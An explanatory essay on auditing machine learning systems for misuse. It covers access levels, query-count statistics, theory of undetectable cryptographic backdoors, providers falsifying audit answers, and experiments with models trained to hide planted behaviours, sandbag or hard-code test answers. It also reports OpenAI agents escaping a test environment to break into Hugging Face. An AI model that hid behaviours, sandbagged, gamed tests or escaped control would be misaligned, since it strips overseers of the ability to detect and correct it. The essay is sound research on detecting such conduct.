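# Choosing how to audit a machine learning system for misuse

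## What a misuse audit examines, who carries it out and what they may see

A misuse audit of a machine learning system examines whether people use the system to do harm, whether they could, and whether anyone would stop them. Machine learning systems are programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. They include the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, face recognition software, and the programs banks use to detect fraud. Because nobody wrote out the behaviour, auditors cannot tell from the code what such a system would do for a determined criminal. They have to test it, study the records of its use, or question the organisation that runs it.

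### Audits, evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define an AI audit as a systematic evaluation of a system, its development and its behaviour against criteria fixed in advance. So an audit needs a criterion, evidence that bears on it, and a conclusion that other people can rely on. Suppose a company states that its chatbot will not write working malware. The auditor first turns the statement into a criterion, for instance that no more than 1 in 1,000 attempts, drawn from an agreed range of requests, yields a program that runs. The auditor then gathers evidence and decides whether the claim holds for the version examined. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), a test supplies one type of evidence, which the auditor weighs along with logs, monitoring output and documents.

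An evaluation is any measurement of a system's properties, and it needs no criterion. "The model solves 40% of these hacking exercises" is an evaluation result. It becomes audit evidence once someone has decided what percentage would be too high.

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an attacker. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) points out that people use the term for two different jobs. A team looking for unforeseen harms needs a wide mix of testers who are free to choose what they try, while a team checking a particular safeguard needs specialists and a fixed protocol. A company that reports red-teaming its system may have done either kind of testing.

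Monitoring is the routine checking an organisation does of its own system. It runs continuously and does not end in a conclusion, but an auditor may use its output or audit the monitoring itself.

Not everyone defines "audit" the same way. In a talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025), Bogen, who leads work on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, said of auditing that "it means many, many things". In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "audit" for checks on what a system produces, mostly after its release, and "assurance" for examinations that also cover how an organisation built and runs it. For misuse, the broader sense of "audit" is more useful, because testing a model's outputs would not reveal a serious problem such as a company never reading its abuse reports.

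### Three kinds of misuse

*User misuse* is harm done by a customer or an intruder, such as a fraudster who has a chatbot write convincing fake letters from a bank. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) refers to this kind when it puts intentional misuse, for example in cyberattacks, first among the risks that auditors of leading AI companies should cover.

*Operator misuse* is misuse by the people whose job is to run the system. For example, a police analyst authorized to use face recognition to find missing persons might use it to find a former partner.

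*Developer misuse* occurs when people who build or train the system make it secretly serve someone's interests. For example, an engineer might train a purchasing assistant to favour one supplier whenever a customer asks for a comparison.

Who can be trusted to search for misuse depends on the kind of misuse. When users misuse the system, the company and the auditor mostly want the same thing, because the company does not want fraudsters among its customers. Its staff also hold the logs and know the product. However, Farley and Lansang (2025) observe in *AI Auditing* that a company's lawyers may prefer not to learn of a problem if the knowledge could bring liability later.

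When operators are suspected of misuse, they are among the people who hold the logs. The organisation's own auditors can still carry out the audit, as long as they do not report to the manager of the team they are examining and they work from records that the team cannot edit.

Developer misuse is even harder to audit, because the developers supply the model, the documentation and often the tests. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor looking for this kind of misuse needs independence from the developers and considerable access to their work, and outsiders seldom get both. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of assurance levels, where audits at the lower levels may catch a company's mistakes but are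 less likely to catch its deceptions.

### Four questions an auditor can ask

| Question | Evidence that bears on it | What a reassuring answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Could the system help a wrongdoer? | Tests of what the system can do, and of what people achieve with and without it | Whether a later version, or the same one with more tools, could help |
| Do the safeguards hold? | Attempts to get round refusals, filters and account checks | Whether someone has found a route that the testers never tried |
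| Is misuse happening? | Logs, account records, reports from victims | Misuse that looks like ordinary use or leaves no record |
| Does the organisation catch misuse and respond? | Case files, interviews, trial incidents | How much harm the system could do when the response fails |

A good answer to one of these does not carry over to the others. A chatbot may refuse every malware request in a test while a customer obtains malware from it by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a wrong conclusion about the whole system from a correct finding about one part. They give the example of a company that loosens a filter or connects a new tool after the audit, which changes the opportunities for misuse even though the model is the same. The error can also occur when the auditor examines the flagship product while a version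 made for one customer runs with weaker safeguards.

### Who audits, with what access, collecting what evidence

"Internal review" and "third-party audit" describe the auditor, while "technical test" describes the evidence, so the three are not alternatives, though people often treat them that way. A company's own staff can try to break its safeguards, and so can a firm it hires or a university group with an ordinary paid account. How much access the auditor gets is a separate choice. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines access by what investigators can obtain rather than by their institutional role, since the same party may get more in one incident than in another.

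In practice, the choices tend to go together. Outside researchers can often only query the public product, while internal teams may see everything about the model, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). But even internal teams lack a complete view, because users and outsiders encounter behaviour that never appears in controlled tests.

A recent case shows how far the labels can mislead. Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation that followed. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. Although they worked on site, they could not query the main model involved, so they had less access to it than a paying customer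 normally has to a public model. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report.

Cen and Alur, like Farley and Lansang, reserve "third-party" for auditors whom the auditee did not hire, and call a hired firm an "external" auditor. The wider sense, which covers any body independent of the auditee, is more convenient, with "hired" or "uninvited" added where the difference matters. An internal audit is then one done by people who do not build or run what they examine, whether they are the organisation's own staff or are brought in to fill that role.

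### Scope and independence

Bogen sorts assessments along two dimensions. One is scope, which runs through four bands:

- **Exploratory:** the auditor looks for any harm, known or not. For misuse, this might mean giving fraud investigators a new voice-cloning tool and asking what they would worry about.
- **Structured:** the auditor works through a set list of harms, such as fraud, stalking and cyberattack.
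- **Focused:** the auditor studies one harm in depth, using several methods.
- **Specific:** the auditor checks one defined measure or claim, such as the 1-in-1,000 limit on malware.

A narrow scope makes it easier to compare systems and to say plainly that one has failed, but the auditor will miss anything the audit doesn't measure.

The other dimension is independence, which Bogen divides into low, moderate and high. It depends partly on who pays and partly on how much control the auditee has over which systems the auditor examines, which questions are in scope and what the public gets to read. HireVue, which makes hiring software, hired a firm to audit its product and required readers to accept a legal agreement before seeing the report. Pymetrics, another hiring software company, funded an audit by university researchers through a research grant, paid before they delivered any results.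 The contract, which the researchers published, let the company edit their findings only to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still criticised the arrangement for apparent conflicts of interest.

An audit of any scope can have any degree of independence, but more independent auditors usually have less access. In her talk, Bogen noted that outside researchers can raise concerns without fear of retaliation from an employer, but often lack the access to investigate further. Insiders have more access, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that the public and other outsiders do not find internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

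This tendency has exceptions. After the US Department of Justice sued Meta over discriminatory housing advertisements, the 2022 settlement required an independent reviewer, listed the information Meta had to provide, and let either side take disputes to court. Legal compulsion secured both independence and access, but only for the narrow job of checking Meta's reports against metrics the parties had already negotiated.

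### Black-box, white-box and contextual access

With *black-box access*, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least this much. The outputs are certain to be the system's own behaviour, whereas a document about the system may misdescribe it, and the same test still works after the developer changes the model. However, nobody can try every input, and Casper and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its restrictions) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off). The auditor also cannot test a filter separately from the model behind it.

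*White-box access* adds the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). Auditors can use these to build stronger attacks. They can also train the model a little further to check whether its refusals hide a dangerous ability.

*Contextual access* covers what surrounds the model: training data, documents, logs and staff. Casper and colleagues call it "outside-the-box" access. It is tempting to picture the three as rungs on a ladder, but white-box access does not include contextual access. An auditor with every weight and no logs cannot find out whether anyone misused the system last week. An auditor with good logs and no weights has a fair chance. ("Grey-box" is best avoided without a definition. Casper and colleagues mean partial access to the model's internals, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-,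 and Black-Box Access* means logs and other deployment records without the internals.)

How much deeper access helps an auditor depends on the task. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and how deeply they could access the target model. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently. But access was decisive for catching a developer who had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. For detecting lies by four large language models, access to one internal layer was crucial, but access to further layers was not.

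None of these tasks is a misuse audit, and the first two used small classifiers built for the experiment. The task about swapped responses is the closest to developer misuse because the party under audit is the one that cheats. In that task, extra queries were a poor substitute for looking inside the system.

### How to score an audit method

Suppose an auditor has nine conversations, four of them misuse and five harmless, and a program that gives each a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The misuse conversations score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The harmless ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The auditor has to pick a threshold and flag every conversation that scores above it.

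| Threshold | Misuse flagged (detection rate) | Harmless flagged (false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.55 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

The *detection rate* is the share of real cases of misuse that the method flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, and a program that flagged every conversation would have a detection rate of 100%, so a detection rate on its own means little.

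*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate misuse from harmless conversations, without fixing a threshold. It is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one misuse conversation and one harmless one, in which the misuse conversation has the higher score. Here that is 16 of 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.8. Chance would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. AUROC is useful for comparing methods, but an auditor has to work at a particular threshold, and where misuse is rare, most flags can be false even at a low false positive rate.

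The same arithmetic applies to judging a whole system. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test whose starting assumption works like a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes that a system meets the criterion, the system passes unless there is enough evidence against it. If the auditor presumes that it does not, the company has to produce the evidence that it does, and a lack of evidence counts against the company.

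## What theory says a clean test result can prove

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot a batch of requests and none of them gets a harmful answer. The chatbot may never give harmful answers, or it may give them too rarely for the batch to catch one. The auditor can use a short calculation to find what rate of harmful answers the test rules out, if the test requests resemble real ones and the company answers them honestly.

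### How many queries it takes to catch a rare behaviour

Let e be the share of inputs that set off the harmful behaviour, and suppose the auditor draws each query at random from those inputs. One query misses the behaviour with probability 1 − e. Independent chances multiply, so m queries all miss it with probability (1 − e)^m. The chance that at least one query meets the behaviour is therefore

1 − (1 − e)^m

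If the behaviour occurs on 1 in 10,000 inputs, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90.5% chance of missing it and coming back clean.

To work out how many queries are enough, the auditor first picks n, the chance of a miss that they will accept (0.05 for 95% confidence). They then need (1 − e)^m to be no larger than n. Because 1 − e is never larger than exp(−e), it is enough for exp(−em) to be no larger than n, and taking logarithms gives

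m ≥ ln(1/n) / e

For 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the auditor needs about 3/e queries.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Queries for 95% confidence | Queries for 99% confidence | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 1% |

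Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more queries, but testing for a behaviour that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many.

Solving the same formula for the rate gives the *rule of three*: after m queries with no findings, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/m. At that confidence level, 300 clean queries rule out rates above 1%. To support the claim that no more than 1 in 1,000 malware requests succeeds, an auditor needs about 3,000 attempts without a success. If one attempt succeeds, the limit rises to about 4.7/m, and the auditor needs about 4,700 attempts in all.

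A low failure rate can still mean a lot of harm. A service that handles 10 million requests a day and fails on 1 in 100,000 of them produces 100 harmful answers daily. The same formula gives an attacker's chance of success. A criminal who can automate 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of getting past a safeguard at least once if it fails once in 1,000 tries, unless somebody notices the attempts and closes the account first.

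All this assumes that the auditor recognises every harmful answer. If the person or program grading the answers notices only half of the harmful ones, the auditor needs twice as many queries. The queries also have to be independent. An auditor may learn little more from 3,000 rewordings of 30 requests than from the original 30.

### When test requests differ from real ones

The e in these formulas is a share of the inputs that the auditor drew from, and users may send a very different mix. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) works out how badly this can mislead an auditor with black-box access. Srivastava considers a model that behaves safely unless an input turns on a hidden switch, where such inputs are rare in testing but common in use. The switch can be unintentional, as in one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car whose test data contains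 little snow, sold to someone who lives where it snows constantly. For misuse, the equivalent might be a chatbot that testers question in English and a fraud ring questions in another language.

Let d be the share of real inputs that turn the switch on, and L the extra harm done when it is on, measured from 0 to 1. Compare a safe model with one that differs only when the switch is on. If no test query turns it on, the auditor gets the same answers from both models. Their true risks differ by dL, so any single estimate must be wrong by at least half of that for one of them. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the two models, the auditor's average error is at least

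(dL/4) × (1 − e)^m

Suppose a system does harm whenever a certain switch is on, and 1 in 100,000 test inputs turn the switch on, but 1 in 10 real inputs do. An auditor who sends 10,000 test queries will get a clean result about 90% of the time, and reporting no risk would then clear a system that does harm on a tenth of its real requests. If the auditor had drawn the queries from real use, about 30 would have given a 95% chance of turning the switch on at least once. A small sample of real requests can therefore be more informative than a much larger test set.

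Choosing queries adaptively, using each answer to decide what to ask next, adds almost nothing in the worst case. Srivastava scatters the triggering inputs at random, so every query is equally likely to hit one, and answers to other inputs give no hint of where the triggers are. The chance of a hit in m queries is then at most m × e, where e is the fraction of inputs that trigger the behaviour. For 1,000 queries and a behaviour on 1 in 10,000 inputs, that is 10%, against 9.5% for blind sampling. The resulting bound on the auditor's error is also weaker than the one above, because triggers scattered this way are as rare in use as in testing. Srivastava leaves open how much adaptive choice helps with models that nobody designed to resist it. It should help when failures cluster or when a near miss helps the tester choose the next query.

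An auditor with white-box access can get around the problem with a good enough *probe*, a program that reads the model's internal activations and classifies the switch as on or off. Srivastava scores a probe by adding the share of "on" cases it gets right to the share of "off" cases it gets right and subtracting 1, so coin-flipping scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. An auditor who knows the probe's error rates can correct for them and estimate how often the switch is on in real use.

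The number of inputs needed depends on the square of the probe's score. By the standard bound Srivastava uses, a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of case needs about 1,150 real inputs to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, while one that is right 60% of the time needs about 18,400. Srivastava's full theorem also estimates how much harm the switch does, but its correction for that estimate fails when triggers are rare, so only the frequency estimate is safe to rely on. The frequency estimate still requires inputs from real use and a probe already checked against known cases.

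### Faults that no efficient test can find

In the cases described so far, enough queries would eventually expose the fault. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a malicious developer can make a fault harder to find than one hidden in a rare place. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it work out how to alter a few digits of any application so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

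"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a developer can hide a backdoor in any model from auditors who have only black-box access. The developer adds a mechanism that checks each input for a digital signature, which only the holder of the key can produce. No efficient test by queries can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. A test is efficient if its running time doesn't explode as the problem grows, so the proof doesn't rule out detection by an auditor with unlimited computing power, who could search every input. The proof also assumes that *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

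Another version works on certain simple networks with one hidden layer, where even an auditor with white-box access, including all the weights and the training data, may be unable to tell a tampered model from an honest one. This requires stronger assumptions about how hard it is to solve particular problems on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or to find a hidden cluster in a random graph. The developer can run the agreed training program on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers it starts from, so an auditor who checks the code and the data would still miss the fault. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) has since extended white-box undetectability to a class of deep networks with restricted designs.

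Later papers found ways for a defender to avoid having to detect the fault by inspecting the model:

- **Catching the trigger in use.** Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender the model and one particular input, and ask whether that input is the trigger. They require the attacker's method to work for a trigger picked at random. The defender can then succeed for any class of models simple enough to learn efficiently from examples. For models as flexible as general computer programs, an efficient defence is impossible under strong cryptographic assumptions.
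- **Removing the fault unseen.** Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see. Their methods query the model at random points and combine the answers so that a fault on a few chosen inputs no longer matters. They work when the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, which is a lot to ask of a chatbot.
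- **Relearning the trigger rule.** Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can plant a fault only through the labels on poisoned training examples. If training can teach the model the secret rule, a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn it too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each trained on 10,000 poisoned triggers. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was hard to learn, both sides did no better than chance, so the attacker had no working backdoor to hide. But an auditor who does not yet know about a fault has no labelled examples of it. An existing search method found good enough examples for simple triggers, but usually failed when the trigger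 combined ten separate strings.

### When the company answers dishonestly

A company that can recognise the auditor's queries can deceive the auditor without cryptography, by giving it better answers than everyone else gets. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report on how Meta responded when Japanese regulators searched its public library of advertisements for scams. Meta tracked the regulators' search terms, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scam advertisements that came up. The regulators then saw fewer scams, and Meta avoided the cost of checking advertisers systematically.

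A company can pass an audit it should fail by falsifying very few answers. Most of the theory concerns fairness audits, where the auditor checks whether a system approves two groups at similar rates. With 400 queries split equally between the groups, changing one answer moves a group's approval rate by half a percentage point. As Godinot and colleagues point out, a company can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers. The arithmetic for misuse is similar. If a chatbot complies with 1% of malware requests, 400 test requests produce about four harmful answers, and the company can pass the test by replacing those four with refusals.

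One defence is to slip in *canaries*, queries whose true answers the auditor already knows, perhaps from using the public product. If the company changes m of n answers, and each of k canaries has a chance q of passing for an ordinary query, the auditor catches the company with probability

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

The detection formula also applies here, with changed answers as the rare behaviour. If two in 400 answers are changed and the audit uses five canaries with q = 0.8, the chance of detecting a change is 2%. Raising it to 95% would take about 750 canaries, which is more than the total number of queries in the audit.

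Godinot and colleagues therefore propose hiding which queries count. The company answers a much larger agreed set, and the auditor uses a cryptographic lookup to read some of the answers without revealing which. To be confident of passing, the company has to falsify answers across the whole set. In their calculations for three datasets, hiding the queries often roughly doubled the chance of catching a company that falsified answers. When one group was very small, the chance stayed low even with 50 canaries.

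The canaries matter because they give the auditor something to compare with the company's answers. According to *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), an auditor with a single interface cannot detect any manipulation that brings the results within the permitted limit. A second source of answers, such as an ordinary customer account, provides another check. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) relies instead on what the auditor already knows about which answers are likely.

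A company can also answer honestly and change the model afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the company must keep its answers to the audited queries, in case the auditor repeats them, but may change all the others. Under this assumption, if the company's models are flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing queries protects the auditor better than random sampling.

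Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a system's decisions can change after an audit without contradicting its results. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups and approves half of each. An auditor checks 400 decisions, choosing the ones that would constrain the lender most. The lender can still approve 80% of one group and 20% of the other without changing any decision the auditor checked. A larger audit would reduce the possible gap in approval rates, but eliminating it would require checking every decision the lender might want to change.

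### Which kinds of misuse the worst cases cover

A fair objection is that many of these theorems describe systems built to defeat an auditor, while ordinary misuse is not concealed with cryptography. Srivastava accepts that the bounds do not show that typical trained models have hidden switches. How much the objection helps an auditor depends on the kind of misuse.

The worst-case theorems mostly don't apply to user misuse. A jailbreak is usually a weakness that nobody planted, and criminals have to find it before they can use it. Testers who search as criminals do can find it too, and they can follow up on a half-refusal, which the theorems assume they can't do. There are theoretical exceptions. For example, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) construct models for which no filter much faster than the model can tell harmful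 prompts from innocent ones, though they concede that the models are contrived.

The objection does not affect the counting formulas, because they do not assume an attacker. But the auditor has to choose between random sampling and a directed search. Random sampling can support a statement such as "the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000", but it is a poor way to find jailbreaks. A directed search is better at finding them, but the rule of three does not apply to it, because the testers did not choose their attempts at random. If they find nothing, the auditor can report how hard they tried but cannot infer a failure rate from that.

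An operator can misuse a model that has no fault. When a police analyst looks up a former partner, the face recognition system works as designed, and no number of test queries would reveal the abuse. The results on dishonest answers matter more here, because the people under suspicion may control what the auditor sees.

The worst cases apply most directly to misuse by the developer, who chooses the weights and has a reason to hide something in them. But a developer can also plant a fault by ordinary training, without any cryptographic protection, and only experiments can show how often auditors catch such faults. A suspect who controlled the weights or the random numbers used in training could in principle hide a fault from every efficient test, but by Kaneko's result, one who could only mislabel training examples could not.

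## Experiments in which auditors look for a planted problem

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a model seldom learns whether it had a fault. Records of past audits therefore cannot show how often a method misses faults. To measure a detection rate, researchers need to know what is wrong with the model before the audit starts. Occasionally a real fault is already public knowledge. Otherwise, researchers have to build a fault into a model and see whether auditors find it. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. The experiment also needs some harmless models to measure false alarms.

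These experiments bear on an older dispute about how much access auditors need. In 2024, most outside audits of leading AI systems consisted of sending queries and reading the answers. Casper and colleagues argued that year, from a review of existing research, that this black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who can only send queries learns only about the inputs they think to try, and a system can pass a simple test for discrimination while reasoning in a biased way. An auditor who can also read the training data and the developer's documents can trace a problem to its source and design better tests. With planted faults, researchers can give the same auditor different kinds of access and count how many faults the auditor finds with each.

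### Catching customers who retrain a model to do harm

Some AI companies let customers *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on examples the customer supplies. An insurer might do this to teach a chatbot its claims rules, but a criminal might do it to make the chatbot stop refusing harmful requests. The company has the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one, so it can check each fine-tuning job before the customer uses the new model.

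Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested whether an AI agent could detect malicious fine-tuning. They fine-tuned eight malicious models and five benign ones through OpenAI's service. All the malicious training sets passed ordinary content filters. The benign sets included difficult cases, such as insecure code written for teaching and text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data.

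The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. The agent chose its own steps and ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10. It audited every model 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of benign ones per set. The table shows how many audits of malicious models raised an alarm when the threshold allowed a false positive rate of 1%.

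| What the agent could use | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the two models | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| The training data | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| Training data, questions, and harmful requests adapted to the data | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| All tools | 56.2% | 0.811 |

The agent caught almost nothing by asking questions alone. Many of the malicious models seemed fairly safe unless a request came in a particular form, which the agent could not guess. The training data often revealed the form, but even then, asking a few questions added nothing to reading the data. Broader tools did help. Adding a standard set of 330 harmful requests raised the detection rate to 35.6%, and adding summaries of the whole training set instead raised it to 43.7%. When the agent could rewrite the harmful requests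 to suit what it had read, the rate reached 47.7%. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, similarly found that black-box audits missed a model's hidden loyalty unless the auditor knew whom the model served, while screening the training data exposed it.

The 56.2% detection rate depends on allowing a single false alarm, which is a false positive rate of 1% in 100 benign audits. If the company raises the threshold enough to avoid that alarm, the detection rate drops to 6.2%. One false alarm in 100 is also compatible with a true false positive rate of nearly 5%, by the same arithmetic as for test queries, and the uncertainty is even greater because the 100 audits covered only five models. If few of a company's customers are malicious, most of its alarms could be false even at a rate of 1%.

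Egler and colleagues improved detection by repeating the audit. A second agent read ten finished audits of the same model, could investigate further, and gave a final score. With only the training data and questions, this raised the detection rate from 5.6% to 49.4% with no false alarms. A single agent sometimes focuses too much on a few examples, and its scores vary from one audit to the next.

Some of the false alarms were partly right. Fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, and the Kashmiri model sometimes went along with harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent. The "benign" label described the customer's intent, while the agent scored the model's behavior. A company that uses such an agent has to decide which of these it wants to audit. The Kashmiri model is a false alarm if the company wants to find malicious customers, but it may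 not be if the company wants to keep unsafe models out of use.

### Finding a behaviour that the developer hid

An auditor who suspects the developer usually has less information, because a developer who plants a fault is unlikely to share the examples used to plant it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests auditors who have only the finished model. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy, and another is giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. Some are much milder, such as constant flattery.

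Every behaviour comes in four versions. The researchers planted it with either example conversations or documents describing a model that behaves that way. They then trained the model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned the target, used whatever extra tool it had, and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent ran 16 times on each target model with each set of tools.

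With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised that to 58.0%. Chatbots learn to respond within a format that marks whose turn it is to speak. The tool drops this format and has the target continue a piece of plain text, where it may reveal things that it has learned to hide when answering as a chatbot. A second AI model writes many different openings for the target to continue. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

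White-box tools helped only on some models. When the problem was planted with documents and the model had the weaker training against confessing, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When the problem was planted with example conversations and the model had the same weaker training, they made almost no difference. With the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by nearly 4 percentage points. The hardest models to audit combined example conversations with the stronger training. On these, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points.

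### Why good tools went unused or were misread

The agent often ignored extra tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without the second model, the agent never tried it. Another tool let the agent write the first words of the target's answer, which can push a model into saying something it would normally avoid, but the agent often chose words that the target would probably have said anyway.

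Tools could also misdirect the agent. One gave it summaries of 50 conversations produced by Petri, an automated auditing program. Agents that read the summaries asked the target about a third as many questions, and in half of those runs they used the questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. They found some behaviours that ordinary chat missed, but their overall success rate fell to 30.9%. The rate was even lower, at 22.3%, with a white-box tool meant to make the target more honest. This tool often made the target report faults it did not have, which the agent then investigated.

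Agents sometimes failed to interpret the evidence correctly even when a tool produced the right evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A white-box tool detected internal activity related to input and output formats in competitive programming, which was a strong clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another target grew increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this behavior, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

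So a tool has to be tested with the person or agent who will use it, since showing that it can produce evidence of a fault isn't enough. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. Their agent and the one that checked fine-tuning jobs both ran on models that newer ones have since surpassed, so the detection rates are more useful for comparing tools than for predicting what an audit would catch today.

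### When some of the suspects are innocent

All 56 AuditBench models contained a planted problem, and the agent was told so. It could also make ten guesses, with no penalty for wrong ones if one was right. An auditor of a real system has to allow that there may be no problem.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had human auditors look for models that sandbag, meaning that they do worse on a test than they could. A developer might train a model to sandbag so that it looks too weak to be dangerous. One team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that did not. To confuse the auditors, the team was allowed to give any model odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

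The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect the models' activations. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other, and accused all three innocent models, mostly because the odd habits looked suspicious in the transcripts. The white-box evidence was better but still mixed. A probe, which reads a model's activations, correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but the odd habits also triggered it in innocent models, and the auditors found its results hard to trust.

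The auditors then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and got two of the five right. Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to bring out a sandbagging model's full ability. The same training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it is a good way to find out what a model can do but weaker evidence that somebody hid that ability. Taylor and colleagues point out that they had too few models and only one team of auditors, so two out of five isn't a reliable detection rate.

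### Trading access for data or computing power

Auditors rarely get everything they ask for, so it helps to know what they could accept instead. Goyal and colleagues measured this by training neural networks as auditors and scoring them at every combination of access, number of queries and network size.

Combinations of resources with equal scores can be joined by lines, like contour lines on a map. If one line passes through both "deep access, few queries" and "shallow access, many queries", the auditor can trade some access for more queries and still get the same score. If adding a resource never raises the score, the auditor has no reason to negotiate for it.

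Their lie-detection task gives an example of such an exchange rate. The auditor sees replies from large language models, some of them instructed to deceive, and has to pick out the lies. The table gives average AUROC scores.

| | 100 conversations to learn from | 3,000 conversations to learn from |
|---|---|---|
| No view of the model's internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| A view of one internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

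Thirty times as much data did not quite make up for lacking access to the layer. An auditor who could see that layer had little reason to ask for other layers, since each one added 0.01 or less. But how well extra data substitutes for access to a model's internals varies by model. For one of the four models, from the French company Mistral, extra data could replace that access.

For fairness audits, by contrast, more queries help more than deeper access. The auditor estimates the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. With a reasonably large auditing network, more queries cut the error in that estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This gap is already present in the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them. A company that does not want to give deeper access to its model could reasonably offer more queries instead.

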